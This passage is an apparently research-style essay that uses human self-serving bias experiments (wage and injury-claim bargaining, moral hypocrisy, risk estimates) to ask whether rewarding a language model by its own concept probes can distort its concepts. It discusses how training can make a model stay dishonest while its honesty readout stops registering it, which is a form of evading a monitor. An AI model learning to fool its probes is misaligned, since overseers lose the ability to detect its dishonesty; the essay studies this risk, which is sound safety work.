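# Motivated reasoning in humans as evidence on whether reward can distort an AI's evaluative concepts

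## What the comparison with human bias is meant to show

People who judge fairness well in general often judge it worse when they have a stake in the answer. Imagine a department head, Ruth, whose colleagues trust her to settle their quarrels. When two of them argue over credit for a joint project, she works out who had the idea and who put in the hours, then proposes a split that outsiders also find fair. Later she disagrees with a colleague about credit for their own joint project and asks for two-thirds, though an outsider with the same facts would say half. Ruth isn't lying when she argues that she had the idea and worked the late nights. She considers the same kinds of reasons in other people's quarrels, but she gives them more weight here than she would if somebody else had offered them.

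A self-serving bias shifts a judgment in the direction that benefits the judge. One possible cause is motivated reasoning, in which a wish to reach a particular conclusion shapes the reasoning. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) counted any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning as a motive. People may want an accurate answer, whatever it turns out to be, or they may have what Kunda called a directional goal, which is a wish for one answer in particular. Kunda argued that both kinds of goal affect reasoning by influencing which beliefs and strategies a person brings to the problem. For example, someone who hopes to do well at university may recall past successes more readily than failures, and may come up with a theory about why their personality suits academic work.

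Kunda also argued that people can't believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they reach the conclusion they want "only to the extent that reason permits". Faced with strong arguments on the other side, they often give in. Ruth can argue that she deserves two-thirds of the credit, but she probably couldn't persuade herself that she deserves all of it. People don't notice, though, that their search was lopsided from the start, and that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted that one instead.

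People now use motivated reasoning, an ordinary human failing, as an argument in a dispute about whether rewarding an AI system in training can distort its evaluative concepts. Evaluative concepts, such as fairness, danger, blame and honesty, are the ones a mind uses to assess things.

### Rewarding a system by its own concept

A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns a text into a prediction of what comes next. The intermediate values it produces as it processes a text are its internal activity. Gradient training sets the adjustable numbers. For each one, the training program calculates whether a small increase or decrease would improve the score on some task. It then adjusts them all and repeats the process many times. At first the task is predicting text. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a reward function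 scores each attempt, and the adjustments make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Predicting text well takes some grasp of what the text is about. A system's world model is the part that represents and predicts how things are, and for a system that learns from human writing, the world includes people who lie, keep promises and blame each other. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that this is why current systems have to understand concepts like honesty at a very early stage. He adds that a system can know what honesty means without caring about it.

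Researchers can partly observe such concepts with a concept readout, which turns a network's internal activity into a score for one concept. The readout is usually a probe, a small classifier. To make one for honesty, researchers gather texts they have labelled honest or dishonest, record the network's activity on each, and fit the classifier to tell the two groups apart. They can then monitor the readout's score and also use it as part of the reward.

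One reason to want this is cost. A computer can cheaply check whether a program runs, but not whether a long answer about economic history is true. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model with web search to label claims as supported or false in answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT, a mid-sized open model from Google. They then trained probes on Gemma's internal activity to reproduce the labels. Whenever a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it, and further probes scored the retractions and corrections. Those scores were used to calculate the reward, at about a ninetieth of the cost of checking with the stronger model.

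The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original. Catching and repairing errors accounted for 48 of those 58 percentage points, with 35 coming from placing corrections inside the answer as the model wrote it and 13 from the corrections putting claims right. Only 10 came from the model becoming less prone to make false claims. So the experiment is good evidence that a model's own representation of truth can be useful in training, but weaker evidence that rewarding it makes a model much more truthful when its answers aren't checked.

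Another reason is that ordinary rewards score only what a system writes. Training on them produces writing that scores well, but many different internal processes could produce that writing, some of them deceptive. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), a forum post, gives this as the main reason for putting a model's own concepts into the reward. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes a simple version of such a reward, which uses a lie-detecting probe's score as a penalty during training.

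The most ambitious proposals don't require anyone to write definitions, because they rely on concepts the AI has already learned from us. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) suggested that a capable AI may end up with an internal concept of human values, or of what its user intends, and that with good enough tools people could aim the system directly at that concept. Similarly, in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) suggested finding whatever activity represents "human flourishing" inside the system and setting the system to value that. Byrnes considered this the least bad plan available rather than a good one, and had become more pessimistic about it by 2025.

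### Decoupling, and why wide use might prevent it

All of these proposals run into reward pressure, the tendency of training to change a system in whatever way raises its reward. If the reward is a high honesty score, training can raise it by making the model more honest, or by leaving the model as dishonest as before but changing it so that the readout stops registering the dishonesty. Gradient training doesn't distinguish between the two. As Byrnes put it in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), "The river wants to flow into the sea", and anyone who tries to block this pressure should expect the learning algorithm to find a way round that they didn't think of.

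A readout has decoupled from the concept it was built to measure when its score stops tracking that concept. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz, another AI writer, calls training on such readouts the most forbidden technique because it ruins the tool that would have revealed the problem. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes both and agrees with them about language models, but has some hope for systems built more like brains.

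There is reason to expect the bad improvement to be the easy one, at least in some set-ups. A habit such as deceiving people probably depends on many parts of the network, which training can change only slowly. A probe may measure only a single pattern of activity. If the gradient can run through the probe, as *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* points out, the easiest fix is to shift that one pattern a little and leave the habit alone. Prasad and colleagues avoided this by running their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, whose activity training could not change.

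One objection to all this could be called the entanglement reply. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post gave a short version, suggesting that the brain's own way of reading other people's feelings may hold up under reward because an accurate model of what others feel is useful for so much else. Similarly, a language model uses its concept of honesty for much more than passing an honesty check. It also uses the concept to predict what a character in a novel will say next, to choose between two web pages that contradict each other, and to notice that the other side in a negotiation is bluffing. If reward distorted the concept until a misleading answer registered as honest, the model would get worse at these tasks too. Training still scores the model on tasks like these, so it would counteract the distortion. Answering honestly would also raise the honesty score, without harming the model's other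 abilities. Gradient training should find that easier than distorting the concept, and leave the concept as it was.

This is a serious argument because it requires neither trust in the model's good intentions nor a perfect probe. But it rests on some assumptions, and Byrnes challenged one of them in replying to the commenter. Byrnes wrote that a system that learns to get around a readout still has an accurate model of the thing in question, but the readout no longer detects it. Usefulness protects the concept, but the proposal also needs something to protect the link between the concept and the score. A defender of the entanglement reply therefore has to add that the readout measures the same activity the other abilities draw on, so that nothing can shift the score without disturbing them too. Whether that is true depends on the particular probe.

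The reply also assumes that there is one concept to protect. A model might instead have a loose collection of rules of thumb, one for novels and another for negotiations, and reward could distort one without changing the others. Experts disagree about how unified language models' internal models of the world are. Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 on a language model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan until researchers blocked 1% of the streets and its performance collapsed, which suggests that it had no consistent map. But in Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, the computer scientist Angjoo Kanazawa says that language models already have a very good world model and that people don't understand how it works.

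Even with one concept and a well-placed readout, a gap remains, because the losses counteract a distortion only if the damage spreads. The distortion could be local, with errors only in the cases that earn reward and judgment everywhere else as good as before. Such a distortion would not hurt the system's performance on novels or negotiations. People like Ruth suggest that this can happen even to a concept that a mind uses all the time.

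### The human counterexample

Laid out in steps, the argument from human bias runs:

1. People use their concept of fairness for a great many purposes, and would get on badly without it.
2. When they stand to gain or lose by the verdict (a self-relevant case), they judge fairness worse than they do in cases where they have no stake.
3. The wish for a favourable verdict causes the difference.
4. Their judgment of other cases stays good, and so do the abilities that depend on it.
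5. Reward acts on the concepts of a trained system in much the way that wishes act on a person's.

Reward can therefore distort a system's judgment in the cases that earn reward, even when many of its abilities rely on the concept behind that judgment and it keeps all of those abilities.

The first four premises are about people and, if true, they refute the claim that wide use protects a concept in every mind. A defender of the entanglement reply would then have to argue that AI systems differ from people in some way that matters. The fifth premise is that they don't. It is the least certain premise, and no experiment on people can establish it. The conclusion is only that local distortion can happen, which leaves open how often it happens and how bad it is.

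Some writers think the likeness extends to the underlying mechanism. In Astral Codex Ten's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, Scott Alexander speculates that motivated reasoning happens because reward has partial control over belief. If reward had full control over what people believe about their taxes, they could train themselves to feel certain that the forms were done, and even a letter from the tax office wouldn't change their minds. With only a little control, reward could still teach them not to check. This fits Kunda's limit, since reward would distort beliefs where people can avoid checking, but not where the evidence reaches them anyway. But Byrnes, for one, holds that brains update beliefs and desires separately in a way that language models don't.

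### Where a biased judgment goes wrong

"Ruth's judgment of fairness is distorted" could mean several things, and they don't all bear on the entanglement reply. Her two-thirds might come from any of these:

- Her standard has moved. She now thinks that having the idea counts for more than doing the work.
- Her standard is what it always was, but she misapplies it to herself. She believes that ideas and work count equally, and her own equal share still looks to her like the bigger one.
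- She has let in lopsided evidence. She remembers her own late nights and has forgotten her colleague's, and on the facts as she remembers them two-thirds would be fair.
- She reports a verdict that she doesn't hold. She knows that half is right and asks for more because she would like more.

Misreporting doesn't count against the entanglement reply. If Ruth privately knows the right answer, her concept is intact, and a readout of it would show that. Lie-detecting probes exist to catch this gap between what a system represents and what it says. If all human bias were misreporting, the counterexample would fail. It probably isn't all misreporting, because people fool themselves even when nobody is watching. *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, another forum post, gives the example of someone who has been playing a computer game all evening. At 10 pm the player knows it is time for bed but reasons,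 with nobody else to persuade, that this turn isn't a natural stopping point and that half an hour late isn't so bad.

Lopsided evidence doesn't refute the reply either, because Ruth applies her concept correctly to a bad sample of facts. It is still a concern for anyone planning to reward a system by its own concept, since the system might learn to avoid whatever would lower its score, much like Alexander's taxpayer who learns not to check. But this problem is different from reward distorting the concept itself.

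A change in Ruth's standard, which looks like the clearest refutation of the entanglement reply, counts against it only if the standard changes for her and stays the same for everyone else. Such a change is hard to distinguish from misapplying the old standard. If she instead comes to favour ideas over work for everybody, she will start to misjudge her colleagues' quarrels too, which is the wide damage the reply predicts.

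The argument therefore depends largely on misapplication. The reward comes from the readout's score in the rewarded cases, so an error confined to those cases is enough to spoil the proposal. A defender could say that a concept misapplied only in one's own case is still sound, and that may be right as a matter of words, but the entanglement reply is useful only if it ensures accurate verdicts in the rewarded cases, which misapplication prevents.

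Kunda's classic account of motivated reasoning gives the defender some support. On this account, directional goals bias which memories people search and which rules they apply on a given occasion, while the rest of their knowledge goes unused. Much of the bias is then in the evidence people consider, and some is in their choice of rule, with little sign that their concept of fairness has changed. Using human bias to prove that concepts can be distorted therefore requires more than this theory provides.

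### What the evidence would have to show

A useful study has to show that people judge well when they have no stake and err when they do. Without the first finding, they may simply be bad at judging fairness, and there would be no distortion specific to having a stake. Showing that they err requires a standard of comparison, such as a known right answer or the verdict of disinterested people who have the same facts.

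The motive is harder to establish. Kunda recounts that in the 1970s, critics argued that every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning could be explained without a motive. People might reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions were more plausible, given what they already believed. Ruth, for example, was there for all of her own late nights and few of her colleague's, so she might overrate her share even if she didn't care who had done more. Experiments can address this by giving everyone the same information and choosing at random who has the stake. Some bargaining experiments do this by giving both sides the same case file and drawing the roles by lot. A gap between the two sides then can't come from what they knew beforehand.

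That still leaves open whether people's beliefs have changed or only the answers they give. One check is to pay them for accuracy. Another is to vary when they learn that they will have to justify their judgments to others, as Philip Tetlock did in experiments that Kunda describes. The warning made people more careful. In a simulated murder trial, for instance, they relied less on whichever evidence came first, but only if they were warned before they saw the evidence. A warning given afterwards, but before the verdict, made no difference. People who were only adjusting their answers for an audience could have done so at either point, so the error must have arisen while they were taking in the facts. These errors came from haste, and nobody in the mock trial stood to gain from the verdict, so the finding doesn't settle at what stage self-serving errors arise.

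## Experiments on fairness and blame

The simplest experiments on self-serving fairness change who did the work and keep everything else the same. In 1979 the psychologists David Messick and Keith Sentis asked people to imagine two workers, one who had earned $25 for seven hours on a task and another who had worked ten hours. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) reports that people valued the ten hours at an average of $35.24 when they imagined having worked them themselves, and $30.29 when they imagined that the other person had. At the first worker's hourly rate, ten hours comes to $35.71, which is $10.71 more than the first worker earned. People gave themselves nearly all of that extra money but gave the other person only about half.

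A reasonable person could defend either figure. Both answers come from people with a stake, and there is no impartial answer to compare them with. The comparison therefore shows that a stake changes people's verdicts, but it is only an assumption that they would judge well without one. The money was also imaginary. In a 1974 experiment that Thompson and Loewenstein describe, Van Avermaet had people fill in questionnaires and then gave each of them $7 to divide with another participant. People who believed they had worked longer and completed more kept $4.68 on average, $1.18 more than half. People who believed they had worked less time and completed less kept $3.33, only 17 cents less than half. But Van Avermaet asked them to take their "share" without saying that it should be fair, so some of them may have known that they were taking too much.

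### Two sides of a wage dispute

Thompson and Loewenstein avoided this problem by asking negotiators to judge privately what was fair, separately from the bargaining. In their first experiment, 42 business students negotiated wages at a small steel company in pairs, with one student playing the union and the other the management. Both read the same five-page account of the dispute. They then exchanged written offers, with each exchange counting as a day. After two days without a deal, a strike began that cost both sides more as it went on. The students' course grade depended on how well they did in the negotiation, not on their idea of a fair wage, which they wrote down beforehand "from the vantage point of a neutral third party" and kept from the other side.

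Although nobody gained by exaggerating, union players put the fair wage at $10.61 on average and management players put it at $10.46. Each cent of that 15-cent gap was worth $40,000 to the union and $50,000 to the management in the game. Pairs who disagreed more about the fair wage had longer strikes.

In the second experiment, 180 people negotiated a salary between $24,000 and $26,000, playing either a teachers' union or an education board. They took part for course credit or a $10 fee, so they had little at stake beyond the role. The union side's view of a fair salary was on average $355 higher than the board side's among pairs who gave their views before bargaining, and $170 higher among pairs who gave them afterwards.

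Some pairs read a page of background about the previous year. It mentioned both favours to the teachers, such as help with tuition fees, and hardships, such as bigger classes. On average, 28 outsiders who had read the page thought it favoured neither side. Teachers who read it put the fair salary at $25,273, against $25,122 for teachers who didn't, while the board's figure didn't change significantly. So information that outsiders considered balanced on average made the teachers' judgment more partisan.

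After the bargaining, Thompson and Loewenstein unexpectedly asked participants to list the facts they remembered. On average, they recalled 4.18 facts in favour of their own side and 3.52 in favour of the other, and those with more lopsided recall tended to have more self-serving ideas of a fair salary. But participants didn't rate the facts favouring their own side as more important. This looks like selective memory, but the test came after each side had spent days of game time with its own case in mind.

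The two experiments come closest to showing competence on neutral cases with the 28 outsiders, who had no role and could see that the page was balanced. The outsiders were asked only which side the page favoured, so their answers don't show that people without a role would agree on a fair salary. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review of this line of work, also describes a field study of teachers' unions and school boards that found the same kind of bias.

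### The injury claim

In 1993 George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff, Colin Camerer and Linda Babcock published an experiment with a much richer case, which other researchers have reused ever since. They adapted it from a real dispute in Texas, in which a motorcyclist hit by a car wanted $100,000 in damages. Stark and Milyavsky (2019) describe the case file in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*. The junction had poor sight lines, and nobody saw the collision itself. The driver admitted drinking earlier in the day, but the evidence conflicted on whether it had impaired him. The motorcyclist may also have been careless, and under Texas law he would get nothing if he was more at fault than the driver. The experimenters wanted an ambiguous case because they expected people to be most biased when each side had many arguments to choose from.

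The experiment randomly assigned each player to be the motorcyclist, who was the plaintiff, or the driver, who was the defendant. Random assignment matters because real lawyers, who also overrate their own side's chances, choose whom to work for (Spamann 2024) and may choose the side they already find convincing. Both players knew that they had the same papers and that a judge had read them and decided on an award. Before bargaining, each player privately predicted the award and named a settlement that would be fair from a neutral point of view.

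The economist David Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe a version in which every $10,000 in the case stood for one real dollar and the defendant started with $10. A prediction within $5,000 of the judge's award earned a $1 bonus. The players then had six five-minute rounds to settle. Each round that ended without a deal cost each player $5,000 in legal fees, and if they never settled, the defendant had to pay the judge's award of $30,560. Two players who expected the same award had a strong reason to settle early, since holding out to the end would cost them a combined $50,000.

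In the 1993 experiment, with 80 undergraduates and 80 law students, plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher than defendants did, and the settlement they considered fair was $17,709 higher. Both gaps are large relative to an award of $30,560, and pairs who were further apart took longer to settle and were more likely to fail to reach a settlement. But the design rests on an untested assumption that people judge such cases well when they have no side. Stark and Milyavsky point out that the experimenters were interested only in whether the roles made the predictions differ, not in whether any prediction was right. A gap means that at least one side is wrong, but we can't infer from it which side that is or how well an outsider would have done.

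It was also unclear whether the bias caused the failed deals. Stubborn people might both overrate their case and refuse to compromise. The same four researchers tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) by varying when people learned their role. One group learned it before reading the file and making their estimates, while the other learned it afterwards, just before bargaining. The researchers reasoned that people find it easier to read a file in a biased way than to revise a fair estimate.

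Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, reports that players who knew their role from the start disagreed more about the award and about what was fair than players who learned it later. They also took longer to settle and failed to settle more often. This is persuasive because both groups knew their roles while bargaining and were playing for the same money. If greed or tactics were the whole explanation, the two groups should have bargained equally badly. As with Tetlock's mock jurors, much seems to depend on people's state of mind when they first take in the facts. However, the late learners had also written down a figure before they had any reason to favour a side, which may have steadied their judgment later.

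The late learners' estimates don't quite supply the missing evidence that people judge neutral cases competently, even though these participants judged the case before they had a side. They got their roles at random after making their estimates, so the future plaintiffs and future defendants would have agreed on average even if all of them had been guessing. The experiment shows that having a role shifts people's judgment, but not that their judgment would have been good without one.

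The effect on bargaining has also shrunk. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles early again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller. In a Bayesian analysis, the new data fit the hypothesis of no effect better than the original effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success because the difference was in the same direction, which seems generous. The experiments with this case support the claim that a role biases people's estimates, but the claim that learning the role early makes pairs less likely to settle now looks considerably weaker than it did in 1995.

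Like the 1995 study, Hippel and Hoeppner's replication had players rate how much importance a judge would give to each of 16 legal arguments, eight for each side. Self-serving ratings statistically accounted for the whole effect of early role knowledge on settlement. This fits poorly with Thompson and Loewenstein's finding that people remembered more of their own side's facts but didn't rate them as more important.

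### Do people believe their own estimates?

A one-dollar bonus gives people little reason to be accurate. Stark and Milyavsky call it "largely symbolic", and a player might well give it up for the pleasure of standing firm. Engel and Glöckner (2014) offered much more in *Role Induced Bias in Court*. They had students act as prosecutor or defence counsel in a simulated criminal case and then predict the court's ruling, with €100 for an accurate prediction. The students' predictions still leaned towards the side they had represented, even after they had stopped acting for it.

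Those students had no case left to win and a good reason to be accurate, so they probably believed their biased verdicts. This counts against the suggestion that all self-serving verdicts are misreporting.

The same result makes it harder to say that a *wish* causes the bias, because by the time the students made their predictions, they had a financial interest in being accurate. Engel and Glöckner attribute the bias to coherence effects, in which people who lean towards one verdict distort the evidence until it fits. People assigned a role could begin to lean that way because they know which arguments to look for, even if they don't want anything in particular. Stark and Milyavsky mention a similar finding by Eigen and Listokin, who studied first-year law students in a moot court, a practice hearing before pretend judges. The students were randomly assigned a side to argue, and on average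 each side thought that the law favoured it.

Wishes may still partly explain the bias. Moot-court students want to win, and someone who has played a prosecutor for an hour may keep hoping that the prosecutor was right. Landeo quotes an earlier paper by Kunda, which argued that self-serving biases are fundamentally motivated because they don't appear when people feel no motivational pressure. But none of the bargaining experiments separates wanting a verdict from arguing for it, since every plaintiff did both. The comparison with AI likens reward to a wish, so a bias that comes only from being told to argue one side would support the comparison less.

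### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

If people overlook the other side's arguments, making them consider those arguments should reduce the bias. Several obvious remedies failed before one worked. Telling people about the bias changed neither their estimates nor how often they settled. They expected their opponent to be biased but assumed they were immune themselves. Loewenstein told Scientific American, in *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, that having people write an essay from the other side's point of view didn't work either.

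Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a more specific intervention on 98 business students playing for points towards their grade. Everyone learned their role and read the injury file. Half then read a short warning that people in disputes often don't think about the weaknesses in their case and are unpleasantly surprised by the judge's decision, along with a request to write down the weaknesses in their own case.

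Without this exercise, plaintiffs' predictions of the award were $21,783 higher than defendants', and 35% of pairs failed to settle. With it, the gap was $4,676, and 4% failed to settle. The average pair's legal fees fell from about $27,300 to $13,500. Across both groups, predictions differed by an average of $41,800 in pairs that did not settle and $6,562 in pairs that did.

These numbers are striking, but they come from only 49 pairs, with nine failures in one group and one in the other. Babcock and colleagues concluded that people who thought about the weaknesses in their case showed no self-serving bias, but the standard error on the $4,676 gap was about $6,100, so a true gap of $16,000 would still fit the data. The students might also have guessed what the experimenters wanted and adjusted their estimates to match, as the paper acknowledges. According to Stark and Milyavsky, the full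 instructions even mentioned that plaintiffs' figures were usually about $20,000 higher. But earlier players who heard about the bias without listing any weaknesses hadn't changed their estimates, so the hint alone probably wouldn't have changed the students' estimates either.

The participants had the opposing arguments in front of them all along and could state them when asked. After doing so, they predicted the judge's award almost even-handedly. If the result holds, it fits the view that the bias lies largely in which evidence people consider, one of the four places where a judgment like Ruth's could go wrong. It also suggests that people keep the ability to judge well in their own case but fail to use it, though the experiment didn't test anyone on a case where they had no side.

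### Predicting a judge and deciding what is fair

The 1997 paper reports the effect of the exercise only on predictions of the judge's award. Such a prediction is a factual estimate, though one about a fairness verdict. Stark and Milyavsky tested both these predictions and the players' own verdicts on what is fair, which are more relevant here.

Stark and Milyavsky gave the injury file online to law students at twelve American universities and analysed 468 responses. The students acted as a party's lawyer, whereas earlier players had acted as the party. Stark and Milyavsky also raised all the sums by half to allow for inflation, so the award became $45,840, and offered gift cards worth $50 or $100 for the ten closest predictions. Earlier players had said what would be fair from a neutral point of view, which might have encouraged them to guess the judge's award again. The law students instead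 said what they themselves would consider fair, whatever the judge might award. Half of them first listed weaknesses in their client's case, and most of those named more than one.

The table gives the gap between the two sides in each experiment, as a percentage of the judge's award.

| Experiment | Predicted award | Fair settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 1993, 160 students | 48% | 58% |
| Babcock and colleagues, no exercise | 71% | – |
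| Babcock and colleagues, weaknesses listed | 15% | – |
| Stark and Milyavsky, no exercise | 18% | 36% |
| Stark and Milyavsky, weaknesses listed | −7% | 34% |

Listing weaknesses removed the bias from the law students' predictions, though there had been little to remove, since the gap of $8,172 without the exercise was only marginally significant. The exercise barely changed their judgments of fairness. Students representing plaintiffs named a fair settlement $16,351 higher than students representing defendants did without the exercise, and $15,684 higher with it. So students who had done the exercise could list the weaknesses in their case and predict an impartial judge's decision without favouring their side, but they still called a self-serving sum fair.

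In the bargaining experiments, the students' own verdicts were biased even though their understanding of the case and the judge was even-handed. Of the results in these experiments, this one should most worry anyone who expects a good world model to keep evaluative judgment unbiased.

However, this result could have more mundane explanations. The gift cards rewarded accurate predictions, but nothing rewarded an honest view of what was fair. The students also knew they would soon negotiate from the figures they gave, so some may have treated "a fair amount" as an opening position. Thompson and Loewenstein had ruled that out by keeping fairness verdicts private and out of the grading. Lawyers might also reasonably think it their job to hold a view of fairness that suits the client. But the fairness bias was about the same size as in 1993, when people had played the parties themselves and answered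 from a neutral viewpoint. In standard deviations, which allow for how widely answers vary, it was 0.49, compared with 0.53 in 1993.

Stark and Milyavsky's results provide limited evidence of neutral competence. Across the whole sample, students acting as plaintiffs' lawyers predicted an average award of $48,900 and those acting as defendants' lawyers predicted $46,500, both close to the judge's actual award of $45,840. But individual predictions had a standard deviation of about $34,000, so many students were far off.

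The students also differed in how partisan they were. Stark and Milyavsky had measured each student's need for closure, a preference for clear answers over ambiguity, with a 42-item questionnaire, and students who scored higher were more biased. The bias in predictions was statistically significant only for the 14% of students with the highest scores, while the bias in fairness verdicts was significant for all but the roughly 11% with the lowest. Listing weaknesses helped students with a high need for closure as much as it helped the others, which suggests that they could consider the other side but were less inclined to.

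It is doubtful whether the exercise helps outside the classroom. Stark and Milyavsky note that other researchers tried something similar with practising lawyers assessing their own live cases, and it didn't reduce their overconfidence. Loewenstein later wrote in the Scientific American piece that listing the weaknesses in one's case had helped a bit.

These designs all lack a comparison between stakeholders and impartial spectators judging the same division of money. The spectators' verdicts would show what competent judgment of that case looks like. The economist James Konow, who has worked on how stakes affect ideas of justice, describes mounting evidence in *Blind Spots* (2004) that beliefs about fairness are self-serving. The injury-claim experiments have no impartial spectators, but the research on blame includes a similar group, people who watch somebody else behave badly.

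### Credit, blame and the easy job

People's errors in assigning credit and blame aren't always flattering to themselves. Self-serving attribution is the habit of taking credit for successes and blaming failures on something else. Ruth's claim to two-thirds of the credit would be an example. In a 1979 study that Thompson and Loewenstein describe, Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked both spouses in married couples what share of the housework they did. The two shares generally added up to more than 100%, so it was clear without an impartial judge that at least one spouse had overestimated.

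But people also claimed too much responsibility for bad things, such as marital arguments, which nobody is likely to want the blame for. Ross and Sicoly attribute much of the error to memory, which would explain it without any motive, as with Ruth's late nights. The design doesn't test how well people judge each partner's share of the housework in other couples, so it too relies on the assumption that people are competent on neutral cases.

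Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno studied an effect that is harder to explain by memory. In their experiment, described by their employer, Northeastern University (2008), people had to divide two jobs, one fun and one tedious, between themselves and someone else, either by chance or by choosing. Those who gave themselves the better job then rated how fairly they had acted. Other participants watched a person do the same thing and rated that person's fairness. People who had taken the better job rated their own conduct as fairer than observers rated the same conduct in someone else. Valdesolo and DeSteno call this moral hypocrisy.

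The onlookers in this design have no stake in the act they judge, and it is the same act that the interested people are judging. The bargaining experiments mostly lack this comparison. But the onlookers are different people, so their ratings show that people without a stake see the unfairness, and we have to assume that those who took the easy job would have seen it in others. Selection is also a problem, because the easy job wasn't assigned at random. Someone who thinks there is nothing wrong with taking it is more likely to do so, and would probably have rated a stranger leniently as well.

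In the best-known part of the experiment, some people gave their ratings while trying to remember a string of random digits, which left less attention for anything else. Under this load, people who had taken the easier job judged themselves as harshly as onlookers judged others. They had chosen the easier job too, so selection alone can't explain why the leniency disappeared. DeSteno interpreted this to mean that people react against unfairness at once, whoever is responsible, and then reason their way to excusing themselves if they have attention to spare.

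If that is right, the concept of fairness works well when people judge themselves, but further reasoning overturns its correct verdict. More thinking would then make the judgment worse, whereas it helped Tetlock's mock jurors. The two findings are compatible because extra thought can help people find either the right answer or an excuse, depending on which they want. But this interpretation depends heavily on the digit result, so it matters whether that result can be replicated.

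Valdesolo and DeSteno also reported, in a 2007 paper, that people extend the same leniency to members of their own group, forgiving them for a selfish act that they condemn in an outsider. Robertson and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, tested this online with many more people and fixed their methods and predictions in advance. One experiment put 610 Americans into minimal groups (groups with no real significance), as in the original. The other used 606 Democrats and Republicans. Neither reproduced the original findings. People showed some favouritism towards their own side in the minimal groups and some harshness towards the other side in the political ones, so Robertson and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed.

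The failed replication tested the 2007 claims about groups. It doesn't refute the digit result, which comes from the 2008 paper, but it is a reason for caution about small experiments with the same task.

The closest recent test of the digit result is *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (2025), a set of three studies from Zhejiang Normal University in China. In the first study, 150 students rated how acceptable various misdeeds were, some described as their own and some as another person's. One group did this while remembering a jumble of letters and digits such as "f594jn8", and another while remembering an easy string such as "3333333". Students with the easy string rated their own misdeeds 0.495 points more leniently than other people's, compared with 0.030 points for students with the hard one.

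That result agrees with Valdesolo and DeSteno, but the study isn't a strict replication because the misdeeds were imaginary, so nobody had anything to excuse. The size of the effect is also suspicious. It was about one and a half standard deviations, which is enormous for this kind of experiment, yet students with the hard string said it interfered with their reading only a little more than the easy string did (2.9 on a seven-point scale, against 2.1). The design does have one advantage over the original, which is that the same students judged both themselves and others, so they showed that they could take a stricter view when the misdeed wasn't theirs.

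A third group makes the result harder to interpret. Before rating the misdeeds, these students did a tiring exercise, naming the ink colour of printed words while ignoring their meaning (for instance, the word "red" in blue ink). Tiredness should also leave people less able to reason their way to an excuse, so on DeSteno's account it should have made the students less lenient to themselves. Instead, the difference between self and others doubled to 1.005. An earlier experiment by Du and colleagues found the same thing. *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* suggests that memorising digits leaves people unable to make excuses, while tiredness removes the self-control that restrains selfishness.

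That explanation may be right, but it was made to fit two opposite results, and the second study complicated it further. When the researchers first put students in a bad mood, remembering the hard string of digits made them more lenient towards themselves than towards others. Later work therefore gives the digit result some support under some conditions, but it would be unwise to base a general theory of self-excuse on it.

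## Experiments on risk and probability

Estimates of probability are easier to check than judgments about whether Ruth deserves two-thirds of the credit. If someone says a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time, researchers can tell that the person is wrong and by how much. They can also pay people for accuracy, and someone who keeps overestimating the chance of a pleasant outcome when doing so loses them money probably believes their own estimate. People also judge danger throughout the day, such as when they cross a road or pick up a knife, so if wide use protects an evaluative concept from being distorted by wishes, it should protect the concept of danger.

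The test is only this clean if researchers ask people what they believe, because choices also depend on how much people dislike risk. In *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, Dickinson imagines a bargainer who will get either $100 or $200, with equal chances, if talks fail. Someone with accurate beliefs and no dislike of risk would settle for $150 or more. Someone with equally accurate beliefs and a certain dislike of risk would settle for about $146. But if that second person thought the chance of getting $200 was 54%, they would hold out for $150, just like the first. Dickinson measured beliefs and dislike of risk separately and found that the average participant disliked risk but was optimistic. Optimists reached agreement less often, while dislike of risk had no clear effect on whether people settled.

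### Risk as an excuse for not giving

People often give less to charity when there is a chance that the donation will achieve nothing. They may dislike risk, or they may welcome an excuse to keep the money. Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, separated these explanations by having the same people value the same risks with and without a conflict between their own gain and a charity's. Exley first measured how much money for the charity each participant valued as much as $10 for themselves. Participants then chose between gambles with stated odds and guaranteed sums. In some choices, the gamble and the guaranteed sum both went to the participant or both went to the charity. In others, one went to the participant and the other to the charity.

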